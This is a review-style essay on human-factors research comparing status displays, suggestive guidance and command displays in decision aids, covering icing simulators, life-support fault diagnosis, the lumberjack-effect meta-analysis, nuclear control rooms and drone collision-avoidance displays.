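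The groups were small, however. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, but these are much less informative than one approach by each of 20 pilots, because a pilot who trusts displays will tend to do so every time. If individual pilots' stall rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a comparison between two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. That is almost as large as the greatest gap between the displays that the combined stall rates would allow. The damage from wrong information compared with baseline was much larger, so that finding is safer than the difference between status and command displays.

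Sarter and Schroeder also had to make errors frequent enough to study. A pilot who receives wrong advice on six of 20 approaches has many chances to learn that the aid is unreliable. In service, a pilot might receive one wrong message after years of correct ones, and the experiment can't show how the pilot would react to it or whether a status display would still help.

The project's own software may have been far more accurate than 70%, but its test results don't establish this. Bragg and colleagues tested their neural network in 230 simulated flights. Its estimate of icing severity was off by more than 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and a standard iced one in only 0.31% of the moments sampled. They attribute most of this accuracy to an unrealistically good model of the forces on the control surfaces. The network still did well without measurements of those forces, but in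 every case the simulated aircraft was in steady, level flight with ice on both the wing and the tail. An aid that estimates severity well in those conditions could still confuse wing ice with tail ice on approach.

The choice of icing conditions favoured the aid in one respect, because half of the icing approaches involved tail ice, which is rare in service. The FAA's rule of thumb, to suspect the wing first, would have failed on those approaches but is nearly always right in a real aircraft. Pilots without an aid would therefore probably do better in service than the 30% baseline suggests, and an aid would have to be more than 83% reliable to improve on them. However, pilots in the simulator met ice on 16 of 20 approaches and could expect it, whereas pilots in the project's survey described their worst real encounters as sudden, with a rapid loss of performance. Surprise would make unaided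 pilots do worse and an aid more valuable.

The task was also close to a forced choice between two opposite actions. When ice was present, a message that named the wrong surface implied a recovery that would make the stall worse. Few decisions outside the cockpit are like this. A doctor who follows a mistaken recommendation, for example, may give the second-best drug, which still does some good. Sarter and Schroeder extend their preference for status displays to space flight, medicine and process control, but the harm from a wrong command could be very different in those fields, and so could the break-even reliability.

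A choice between two well-defined conditions is useful for research because it comes close to the one-to-one case. For pilots who knew both recoveries well, any difference in results between the displays was therefore an effect of form.

### Showing the aid's confidence

Bragg and colleagues next planned to study how to keep pilots from relying too much on the aid. One difficulty is that an overall reliability figure does little to help a pilot judge whether a particular message is correct. A 70% reliable aid is better than guessing between two equally likely kinds of ice, so a pilot with no other evidence should follow it every time. A pilot who followed it on a random 70% of approaches, and chose the other kind of ice on the rest, would be right only 58% of the time.

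A pilot who does have other evidence may still gain nothing from the aid. Suppose the pilot alone and the aid each identify the ice correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the pilot can only guess. Overall, the pilot is right 70% of the time, the same as without the aid.

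Now suppose the aid's 70% average combines two kinds of message, half of them 90% reliable and half 50% reliable, which is no better than chance. A pilot who can tell them apart should follow the aid on the first kind and ignore it on the second, and will be right 80% of the time. An accurate display of the aid's confidence could make this possible. If the display were reversed, showing high confidence for the less reliable messages and low confidence for the others, the same policy would be right only 60% of the time, and the pilot would do better without the aid.

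In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a continually updated display of an icing aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with the aid, which was based on a neural network. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw the confidence display. Pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

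They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. For example, a pilot who has raised the flaps and pulled back, and finds the stall getting worse, can still lower the nose. This is probably easier after a low confidence reading, because the pilot is more likely to treat the first response as a guess. Reversal matters particularly for commands, because a wrong command does less damage if the operator abandons it quickly. It was unusually easy in this task, though, because a pilot who ruled out one kind of ice had only one other to consider. A doctor whose first treatment fails may have a dozen other diagnoses to consider, and may not find out for days that it failed.

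The improvement came from changing what pilots knew about the aid's confidence, without replacing commands with status displays. A designer worried about wrong commands could therefore add a confidence reading instead of removing the commands. In theory, the reading restores much of what a bare command hides, since the pilot can again tell a doubtful diagnosis from a firm one. But McGuirl and Sarter's two groups differed in their confidence information, so comparing them doesn't establish whether a command with a confidence reading is as safe as a status display, with or without one.

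Confidence readings can also cause errors. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss asked 41 students to look for a target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. A text message then gave the aid's confidence that a target was present, as 75%, 50% or 25%. These status messages were accurate, since targets were present in the stated percentage of images. Other trials had no aid. When the images were clear, students reported a target in an average of 18.4, 12.5 and 8.2 images out of 24 at the three confidence levels. Targets were present in 18, 12 and 6, so the students adjusted their answers roughly as they should have.

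But when there was no target and the aid's confidence was 75%, students wrongly reported a target more often than they did without an aid. The rate rose from 36% to 63% with clear images and from 57% to 81% with poor images. Spain and Bliss liken this to automation bias.

Some of these false alarms result from a sensible strategy. If targets are present in three images out of four, an observer who is unsure should usually report one. The published averages imply that students with clear images were right on about 70% of the trials on which the aid reported 75% confidence. They would have been right on 75% if they had reported a target every time. The students therefore relied too little on the high-confidence messages if misses and false alarms are equally bad, despite the extra false alarms, but they may have relied on them too much if a false alarm means firing on a harmless vehicle.

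When the images were poor, students also gave the aid's confidence reading more weight if they had been told the aid was good. Spain and Bliss described the same aid to some students as an advanced system with superior test scores and to others as an obsolete one with poor scores. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. With poor images and a confidence reading of 50%, students reported a target in 15.7 images out of 24 if they thought the aid was advanced and in 12.8 if they thought it was obsolete.

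## Laboratory studies of aids that decide more or less

Other researchers have built several aids for a single task that differ in how much of the decision they make. If commands are risky because they choose the action for the user, wrong advice should do more damage when the aid makes more of the decision.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested four aids in a simulated military targeting task at two levels of reliability. One aid analysed information, and the other three supported the decision itself to different extents. According to the summary in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), every aid improved performance when its advice was accurate. When the advice was inaccurate, people decided less accurately than with no aid,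 and the drop was largest when the aid recommended one specific option as the best.

This agrees with the icing experiment. The harm from a wrong recommendation may also depend on how far it narrows the choice, because a person offered several options still has to compare them. Manzey and colleagues expected the same pattern in their own experiments but didn't find it.

### Three aids for one life-support system

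Manzey and colleagues asked 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault, such as a leaking valve, and send the matching repair order. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected part of the system by hand. Students could check the system's state by clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then stayed visible for ten seconds.

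One group of 14 students worked without an aid, and three other groups of 14 each used a different aid. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis, so no group received commands without one. The simplest aid showed only the diagnosis, which makes it a status display. Another added a list of actions to take, combining status and command. The most automated aid also carried out those actions once the student approved them.

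Before they started, the students trained for about four and a half hours and passed a test on the faults. The experimenters told them the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the 19th wrongly.

| What the aid provided | Average time to the correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
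|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, list of actions, and automatic execution after approval | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the nineteenth fault correctly. A wrong diagnosis was therefore very harmful in all three groups. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the form of the aid makes no difference. With 14 people in each group, a comparison between two groups has a margin of error of about 37 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed even the largest effect consistent with the icing results.

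The list of actions also helped little when the aid was right. Students who had it sent the correct repair order no sooner than students who saw only the diagnosis, and they kept the oxygen in range only slightly better. This is probably because the students had already learned what to do about each fault, so the list mostly repeated what they knew. For them, a status message and a command carried nearly the same information, and the command seems to have added almost nothing. A less well-trained group might have gained more.

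Students with the most automated aid responded about eight seconds faster, even though their aid gave the same diagnosis as the others. They seem to have accepted it more quickly. For simple faults, students in all three groups checked nearly all the necessary readings. For the most complex faults, a full check also required trying a control action and watching the result. The group with the most automated aid tended to skip that step, so some of the time they saved came from checking less.

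More automation doesn't always reduce checking, however. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) with essentially the same task, in which the most automated aid acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time. People who used this aid spent longer cross-checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions, probably because approving early didn't make the aid act any sooner.

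The results also give a rough estimate of how reliable this kind of aid has to be to reduce errors overall. Students without an aid diagnosed about 9% of faults wrongly over the same period, while students with a correct diagnosis made almost no errors. A correct diagnosis therefore prevented about 9 errors per 100 faults, while a wrong one added about 36 by raising the error rate from 7% to 43%. The break-even reliability is 36 / (36 + 9), or about 80%, close to the 83% from the icing simulator. The aid in this experiment was right 95% of the time, so the students were better off with it. The estimate depends on a single wrong diagnosis per student, but it is more realistic in one respect, because an aid in service would rarely be wrong as often as the icing displays were.

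### Why people followed the wrong diagnosis

People who favor status displays assume that operators who see a diagnosis can compare it with the evidence. Manzey and colleagues recorded every reading the students opened, so they could tell who had checked the diagnosis. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped at least one necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize that the aid was wrong.

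Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because the readings didn't match the diagnosis, while students who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in, but the timing alone couldn't rule out that some had noticed the conflict and trusted the aid over the readings.

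They ran a follow-up with 88 students, all using the most automated aid, to distinguish between these explanations. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis.

| What happened | Three-aid experiment (18 students followed the wrong diagnosis) | Follow-up (11 students followed it) |
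|---|---|---|
| Skipped a necessary check | 7 (39%) | 6 (55%) |
| Checked everything but could not correctly report what they saw | 11 (61%), not separated from the row below | 4 (36%) |
| Checked everything, reported it correctly and followed the aid anyway | Included in the row above | 1 (9%) |

Only one student knowingly discounted the contrary evidence, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Of the four who had looked at the information without taking it in, three said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal. It had been much lower, but the wrong diagnosis predicted a normal flow. These students may have seen what the aid led them to expect, or they may have read the gauge correctly and then misremembered it. All but four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis recalled every reading they needed, although noticing a conflict would have made the readings easier to remember.

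Over the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. This weakens the argument for status displays, because showing operators a diagnosis gives them something to check but may also influence how they read the evidence. A pilot who sees "ice on the tailplane" might interpret an ambiguous shake as coming from the tail. A bare command could have the same effect on pilots who infer the diagnosis behind it. Manzey and colleagues did not test bare commands, so their results don't show whether status displays or commands interfere more with checking.

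Seeing the aid fail made a larger difference. Half of the students in the follow-up saw one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these 44, two (5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine (20%) of the 44 who hadn't seen the aid fail. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more of the necessary readings (97%, against 92% for the others), even after about 20 correct diagnoses had restored most of their stated trust in the aid.

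A long run of correct advice, by contrast, did not measurably increase the risk. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. These numbers are too small to show that longer experience is safe, and the session lasted at most about two hours. An operator who has used an aid for years could still become careless. But the effect of one early failure suggests that trainers should show operators some wrong messages, whichever form the messages take.

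### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish these failures when either is the first error after a long run of correct output. They associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, which means not monitoring a system closely enough because it usually works.

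Whether an aid displays status or commands should matter less when it gives no message than when it gives a wrong one. A wrong command can lead an operator to take a harmful action, whereas silence leaves the operator roughly where they would be without an aid. The operator may still be worse off than someone who never had an aid, either from lack of practice or from taking the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. The form of earlier messages could affect how much practice the operator has had. A pilot who has been told for years to raise the flaps has had less practice in choosing a recovery than a pilot who has been told only where the ice is.

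In the last block of the life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues took the aids away, and the students had to diagnose and manage faults by themselves. They diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had before using the aids, and faster. The students who had seen only diagnoses and those who had also seen lists of actions got better at controlling the oxygen by hand, but those whose aid had carried out the actions did not.

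A few hours of reading the right actions from a list did not visibly reduce the students' ability to work without the aid. They still had to perform the actions, which may have been enough practice. They also knew the aid was gone, so this part of the experiment could not test whether they would have noticed a missing warning.

### Combining 18 experiments

Onnasch and colleagues looked for an overall pattern in 18 experiments that each compared at least two aids with different degrees of automation. These included the studies by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, and the three-aid experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

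The experiments measured very different things, and few of the papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked an aid as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or reached a later stage, and they ranked working without an aid lowest. They then ranked the conditions by how well people did, treating two conditions as tied unless their difference was statistically significant.

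Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was calculated for each experiment, and the results were then averaged. Tau is +1 if people always did better with more automation, −1 if they always did worse, and 0 if there was no consistent relationship.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
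| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation went with better routine performance and less effort, but less situation awareness (the operator's knowledge of what is happening in the system) and worse performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The benefit to routine performance is the firmest of these results. The harm after a breakdown was significant in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction, with a p-value of 0.03. The more common two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

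These results are weaker evidence than they seem that commands do more good than status displays when an aid is right and more harm when it is wrong. The measure of performance after a breakdown describes people who had to do the task by hand because the aid had stopped working altogether, not people who received wrong advice. Onnasch and colleagues counted errors from following wrong advice as evidence of poor situation awareness, and averaged them with other evidence such as questionnaire scores.

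The two experiments that directly compared status displays with commands contributed only to the first row of the table. Their findings about wrong advice, which are the most relevant here, did not enter the averages for breakdowns or situation awareness.

A positive tau doesn't necessarily mean that a command display beat a status display, even in the first row. Crocoll and Coury's experiment has a tau of +0.71. Four conditions produce this value when all three aids beat having no aid and tie with one another, which fits their finding that every aid saved time. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment has a tau of +1, which is possible only if Onnasch and colleagues ranked the command display above the status display. If that ranking is right, correct commands had an advantage in the icing simulator, although Sarter and Schroeder's summary doesn't mention one. Command displays would then be the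 better choice once an aid is reliable enough, even if it isn't perfect.

### The boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues also suggest that the trade-off becomes much steeper when an aid moves from analysing information to selecting an action, which is the step from a status display to a command display. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They argue that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation and can take over more easily. They advise designers to leave operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over is a serious concern.

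The explanation is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 depends on very little data, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. One was the three-aid experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and members of the same team ran the other. In the three-aid experiment, performance after the breakdown suffered only in the group whose aid had carried out the actions. Students who had been given a list of actions coped as well without it as students who had seen only diagnoses. The experiment therefore places the decline between choosing an action and carrying it out, which is later than the boundary Onnasch and colleagues propose. Manzey and colleagues recommended the aid that listed actions as a reasonable compromise.

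The ranking method can hide this because it records only the order of the aids. If only the most automated of three aids causes a problem, tau is still strongly negative (−0.82 here), and an analyst who sees only tau can't tell which step was responsible. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the problem, so an aid that doubles the number of crashes can have the same rank as one that slightly slows people down.

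The ranking also doesn't separate changes in wording from changes in the information given or in how much of the decision the machine makes. An aid that supports more stages ranks as more automated, so "ice on the tailplane: raise the flaps" would rank above "raise the flaps" alone, even though the longer message gives the pilot a diagnosis to check.

The averages can still help a designer decide how much work to give a machine, but they are much less useful for deciding how to phrase its output.

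### Nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the combined results apply to complex workplaces. They share the accident researcher Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind rather than in degree. They would prefer to study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they observe.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions of the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The operators used computerised procedures to test a plant's pressure-relief system, either manually or with one of three higher degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and their situation awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded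 that the lumberjack effect "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues dispute this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their most important objection is that the aid kept working when the valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid disappears or gives wrong advice, such as an incorrect step in a procedure. A working aid could reasonably help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one could help more.

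This objection seems right, so the nuclear study provides no evidence on whether wrong commands are worse than wrong status messages. The study does address a related worry, that operators who hand work over to an aid will lose track of the plant and be slow to notice when equipment fails. It found no sign of this, although Wickens and colleagues also criticise how it measured awareness. The measure tested whether operators knew how important each reading was, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed.

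They add that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Crews reported the problems it predicts for people who are out of the loop, meaning no longer closely involved in controlling the system. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight because measured performance showed no such decline. People do often misjudge their own performance, but this reasoning is less convincing when the performance measure could easily have missed a decline. The study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, so it could not have shown a complete trade-off.

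Small samples are a problem for both sides. The icing experiment had nine pilots in each group and the life-support experiment had 14 students, and Onnasch and colleagues counted non-significant differences in such experiments as ties. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson published a taxonomy of automation failures, which could help with future experiments because a stuck valve, a silent aid and a wrong command place very different demands on an operator.

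## Trials of collision-avoidance displays for drone pilots

Suggestive guidance rules out some actions without choosing one. It might save time, as a command does, while still keeping the operator involved enough to notice when the aid is wrong. NASA and the FAA tested this kind of guidance in the traffic displays that drone pilots use to avoid other aircraft.

### Staying well clear

US rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. A remote pilot flies a drone from a control station on the ground and can't look out of a cockpit window, so they need a detect-and-avoid system. Its sensors find nearby aircraft, its software predicts conflicts, and its traffic display shows them to the pilot, who decides what to do.

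The separation that the pilot has to keep is called "well clear". Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, give a simplified definition. A drone loses well clear when it is within 450 feet of another aircraft vertically, is on course to pass within 4,000 feet of it horizontally, and has less than 35 seconds left before the two come that close. For aircraft a distance r apart and closing at speed v, the definition estimates the remaining time as:

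(r² − 4,000²) / (r × v)

Two aircraft 18,000 feet (about three nautical miles) apart and closing at 500 feet per second have about 34 seconds left by this estimate. If they are at the same height and heading for each other, they have just lost well clear. Because aircraft can lose well clear while still this far apart, it is much less serious than a stall on approach. None of the losses of well clear in the trial by Mueller and colleagues became a near collision.

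In that trial, the system gave a "corrective" alert up to 75 seconds before a predicted loss, and the pilot was supposed to ask air traffic control for permission to manoeuvre. It gave a "warning" alert when 25 seconds or less remained, and the pilot could then act without asking.

Shively and Fern (2016), in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, distinguish three designs. An informative display shows where the other aircraft is and where it is going, but gives no guidance on how to manoeuvre. A suggestive display shows which manoeuvres would be good or bad, typically with coloured bands over headings and altitudes. A directive display recommends one manoeuvre. These correspond to a status display, suggestive guidance and a command display, but the match isn't perfect, because even the informative display in the trial by Mueller and colleagues came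 with a voice alert, "Traffic, Maneuver Now", which tells the pilot to act but not how.

### The trials that included a command

NASA's first trial compared a basic display with an advanced one. According to Shively and Fern, pilots responded about 14 seconds faster with the advanced display. They lost well clear less often, in about a third of encounters instead of about half, but this difference was not statistically significant. The advanced display contained both a recommended manoeuvre and a tool for testing manoeuvres, so the trial couldn't show which of them helped.

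Rorie and Fern (2015), in *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, separated the two with nine drone pilots. Each pilot used four displays:

- traffic information alone
- traffic information with a "vector planner", which let the pilot try out a heading or altitude and see how safe it would be
- traffic information with a single recommended manoeuvre
- traffic information with both the planner and the recommendation

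Shively and Fern report that pilots took 20 or 21 seconds to send their final manoeuvre without a recommendation and 16 seconds with one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pilots had 2.5 times as many losses of well clear with either display that lacked a recommendation as with the display that had everything, but this difference wasn't significant either.

The idea that commands save time was only an inference in the icing project, but the drone trials measured how long pilots took. Pilots who had a recommendation were no quicker to call air traffic control or to start using the controls. Once they had started, they sent their first instruction much sooner, and Rorie and Fern put the saving in editing time at 46% to 70%.

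They give two likely reasons. Pilots with a recommendation didn't have to work out a manoeuvre, and the software had already entered the recommended one into the autopilot controls, so pilots who agreed only had to send it. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a command from the effect of having less to type. A status display couldn't have filled in the controls because it doesn't recommend a manoeuvre, but a designer could let pilots click on a safe heading in a band, which might save much of the same time.

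Pilots followed 70% of the recommendations. Without knowing whether the other 30% were bad, we can't tell whether the pilots were appropriately sceptical or ignored good advice.

Shively and Fern also summarise an Air Force study that compared bands with informative and directive displays. Pilots responded fastest with bands, and losses were lowest with bands and with an advanced informative display, but none of these differences was significant. The results favoured commands in the nine-pilot trial and bands in the Air Force study, but neither is strong evidence.

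### Sixteen pilots and no command

Mueller and colleagues dropped the directive display from their 2016 trial. Sixteen military drone pilots flew with traffic information alone, with the vector planner, and with two kinds of bands. One kind coloured every unsafe heading or altitude yellow, while the other used different colours for different levels of danger. Monk and Roberts collected the same pilots' opinions for *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays*. They explain that the designers deliberately kept the guidance separate from the controls this time, which removed the problem of the filled-in autopilot.

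| Display | Losses of well clear, Mueller and colleagues | Losses of well clear, Shively and Fern | Total severity of losses | Pilots' rating against information alone (1 = much worse, 5 = much better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | Just under 20% | 9% | 34.4 | – |
| Vector planner | About 10% | 4% | 30.9 | 2.56 |
| Single-colour bands | 6% | 3% | 18.8 | 3.81 |
| Graded bands | 4% | 0% | 3.7 | 4.81 |

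The severity score combines how close the aircraft came with how long they stayed too close. The two sets of loss rates describe the same trial, and neither document explains why they differ. The earlier briefing may have left out losses in which the aircraft were already moving apart, for which the system gave no alert. Every loss with the graded bands was of this kind. Mueller and colleagues attribute these losses to the pilot but call that choice debatable. In both sets, the graded bands had the lowest loss rate and information alone had the highest.

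The bands helped in two ways. Pilots who have avoided an aircraft often turn back to their route too soon, and a band over the return heading shows that turning back isn't safe yet. Pilots could also watch a red band grow towards their current heading and prepare to move before the alert sounded. When the first alert came less than ten seconds before a predicted loss of well clear, pilots with the information-only display lost well clear 73% of the time, compared with 45% for the other three displays combined.

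The vector planner and the graded bands are especially useful to compare because, as Shively and Fern note, both used the same algorithm. The bands were always visible, whereas pilots had to check one heading or altitude at a time with the planner. Pilots had fewer losses with the bands, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). If the difference is real, how easily pilots can see guidance matters as well as what it contains.

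### What the sensor error tested

Half of the pilots in the 2016 trial had perfect sensors, and the other half had sensors with simulated errors. The errors did not significantly affect how often pilots lost well clear or how serious the losses were.

This is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Mueller and colleagues matched the simulated sensor to flight tests by how much an aircraft's displayed position jumped between readings, not by how far that position was from the true one, because a pilot never sees that error. The average jump was 31 feet horizontally and 18 feet vertically in the simulation, compared with 54 and 36 feet in the flight tests.

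Jumps like these make an alert flicker but are unlikely to put a band on the wrong side of the compass. The error the pilot never sees could do that. It is the closest equivalent to a display that reads "ice on the tailplane" when the ice is on the wing, since in both cases the display looks normal but is wrong.

The jitter caused some unnecessary manoeuvres. Aircraft often pass each other 500 feet apart vertically, only 50 feet more than the well-clear limit. When the other aircraft had no transponder to report its height, its displayed altitude fluctuated across the limit and set off false alerts, and some pilots made short detours to avoid traffic that was no threat. Mueller and colleagues report no case in which a sensor error led a pilot to steer towards another aircraft.

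### More varied pilots and control stations

The pilots in NASA's nine-pilot and sixteen-pilot trials already flew drones, and all used the same type of control station. For an FAA report, *An Investigation of Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System*, Williams, Caddigan and Zingale (2017) recruited 16 drone pilots and 16 pilots who had flown only crewed aircraft. They divided the pilots between two very different control stations, one with a joystick and the other with a mouse and keyboard.

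Each pilot faced eight conflicts with each of four displays. The baseline display gave traffic information and alerts. The others added the point where the two aircraft would be closest, bands, or "avoidance areas", which are shapes on the map that show where the drone would lose well clear. To make the task harder, the displays hid all traffic until an alert sounded.

Pilots lost well clear in an average of 2.59 of the eight encounters with the baseline display, 2.39 with the closest-point display, 1.97 with bands and 1.59 with avoidance areas. The type of control station made no significant difference, and both groups of pilots did best with the same displays. This makes it less likely that NASA's results depended on its particular pilots or equipment.

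However, the evidence for bands is weaker in this trial than in NASA's. Williams and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for bands against the baseline, which matches a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The result for avoidance areas is significant under either test. Williams and colleagues suggest that avoidance areas may help by also showing how urgent the manoeuvre is.

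An avoidance area is closer to a status display than a band is, because it marks dangerous airspace and leaves the pilot to work out which headings lead there. If its small advantage over bands is real, more processed guidance isn't always better, even when it's correct. But the closest-point display also leaves the pilot to work out a manoeuvre, and it hardly helped. Avoidance areas may have helped more because they show the whole region to avoid instead of a single point.

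The FAA's follow-on analysis found that pilots responded significantly faster with bands or avoidance areas than with the baseline. Pilots tended to turn if the other aircraft was climbing or descending, and there was some evidence that they preferred to climb or descend when they had less than a minute.

The FAA trial didn't include a directive display. It also didn't show how pilots cope when they aren't expecting traffic, because conflicts occurred every few minutes. *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display* (Williams, 2019) describes a test of another 32 pilots in which encounters were relatively unexpected, but the aim was to evaluate the alerts and where to put them.

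### Why the standard requires bands

RTCA, an organisation that develops aviation equipment standards, used this research to write its first standard for detect-and-avoid systems. The standard required displays to show bands, alerts and guidance for regaining lost separation.

RTCA chose bands over commands largely because it was setting minimum requirements. NASA wanted to find the least information that gave acceptable performance. Traffic information alone led to too many losses of separation, and adding bands reduced them without recommending a manoeuvre. The earlier trials hadn't shown a significant safety benefit from commands. Pilots responded faster with commands partly because software filled in the controls, a feature Rorie and Fern thought unlikely to become a minimum requirement. RTCA's choice is therefore weak evidence that bands are safer than commands, and manufacturers can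 still add commands to the bands.

Commands still appear when a collision is close. Some drones may carry TCAS, the collision-warning system used in airliners, which tells the pilot to climb or descend. Shively and Fern describe a small trial with ten pilots who received both TCAS and detect-and-avoid guidance. They responded in 3.6 seconds on average when the first alert was a TCAS command and 7.4 seconds when it was a detect-and-avoid warning. The command probably wasn't the only reason for the faster response, because it also signalled a more urgent threat.

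Some pilots didn't comply with TCAS, and Shively and Fern point to a good reason for refusing. TCAS can't detect aircraft without transponders, so its command can send a drone towards one. If the drone's radar has detected that aircraft and put it on the traffic display, the pilot can see that the command is unsafe. This status information can reveal the command's error because it comes from a different sensor, unlike a status message based on the same diagnosis as the command.

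### Bands against a recommended route

*User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared bands with a recommended route, a form of directive guidance. Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of both systems handling conflicts between two drones. Eight preferred the route and one had no preference. The pilots also rated the route guidance as significantly more competent and trustworthy.

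The videos put the bands at a disadvantage. A simulated pilot turned to the nearest edge of a band, turned back towards the original course as soon as the band receded, and then had to turn away again. In one conflict, the simulated pilot repeated these turns until the drones were flying side by side. With route guidance, the simulated pilot turned right early and passed behind the other drone.

The bands would also have allowed that turn, and some participants said they would have made it. Participants' most common comment on the manoeuvres with bands was that they would have done something else. The ratings therefore partly reflect the simulated pilot's poor flying. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that the bands may have been hurt more because participants could not fly the drone themselves, and that bands may do better in other kinds of conflict. Some of these researchers work for the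 Dutch aerospace centre that developed the route software.

The route system also had more information, because it used both drones' planned routes while the bands used only current positions and movements. It displayed the other drone's route and the predicted distance between the two drones, so the pilots were judging a command combined with a detailed status display. Participants particularly liked seeing the predicted route and distance. One suggested adding the route to the bands, which would give pilots a recommendation and a way to check it.

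The study still identifies a weakness of suggestive guidance: an operator can choose badly among the permitted actions. Stroeve and colleagues cite an earlier simulation with human pilots, in which some losses of well clear followed a poor choice of manoeuvre or an early return to the route. The system had left both decisions to the pilot.

Opinions like these help predict whether pilots will accept a display, but they are a poor guide to how well pilots will perform with it. In the 2015 trial, pilots implemented manoeuvres fastest with the recommendation but preferred the tool for testing their own ideas. In 2016, pilots rated that kind of tool as worse than no guidance, even though they lost well clear about half as often with it. Pilots may also misjudge their own performance. In the FAA trial, they estimated that they had lost well clear 169 times, but the true number was 269. They underestimated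 most with the baseline display, which didn't show when they had lost well clear.

### Whether bands avoid the trade-off

The break-even calculation requires an estimate of how much harm each form of guidance does when it is wrong. The drone trials measured how well bands work when they are nearly right. The researchers didn't deliberately give pilots seriously wrong bands or compare wrong bands with wrong commands. Shively and Fern mention that an analysis of missing or incorrect data had just finished in 2016, but give no results.

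Bands should be safer than commands when the error is small, because they let cautious pilots leave a margin. If headings from 010 to 060 degrees are unsafe, for example, a sensor error might shift the displayed band to 000 to 050. A pilot flying on 040 who turns right to 050, the edge of the band, is still in danger, but one who turns to 070 to leave some room is safe. A command to fly 050 would endanger everyone who obeyed it, though a designer could get the same protection by building a margin into the command.

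If the system's error is large enough to place the other aircraft on the wrong side, the dangerous headings will have no band over them. The pilot may take the gap as permission to turn that way, and the result would be much the same as with a wrong command. Graded bands make this turn more tempting because they would colour those headings green.

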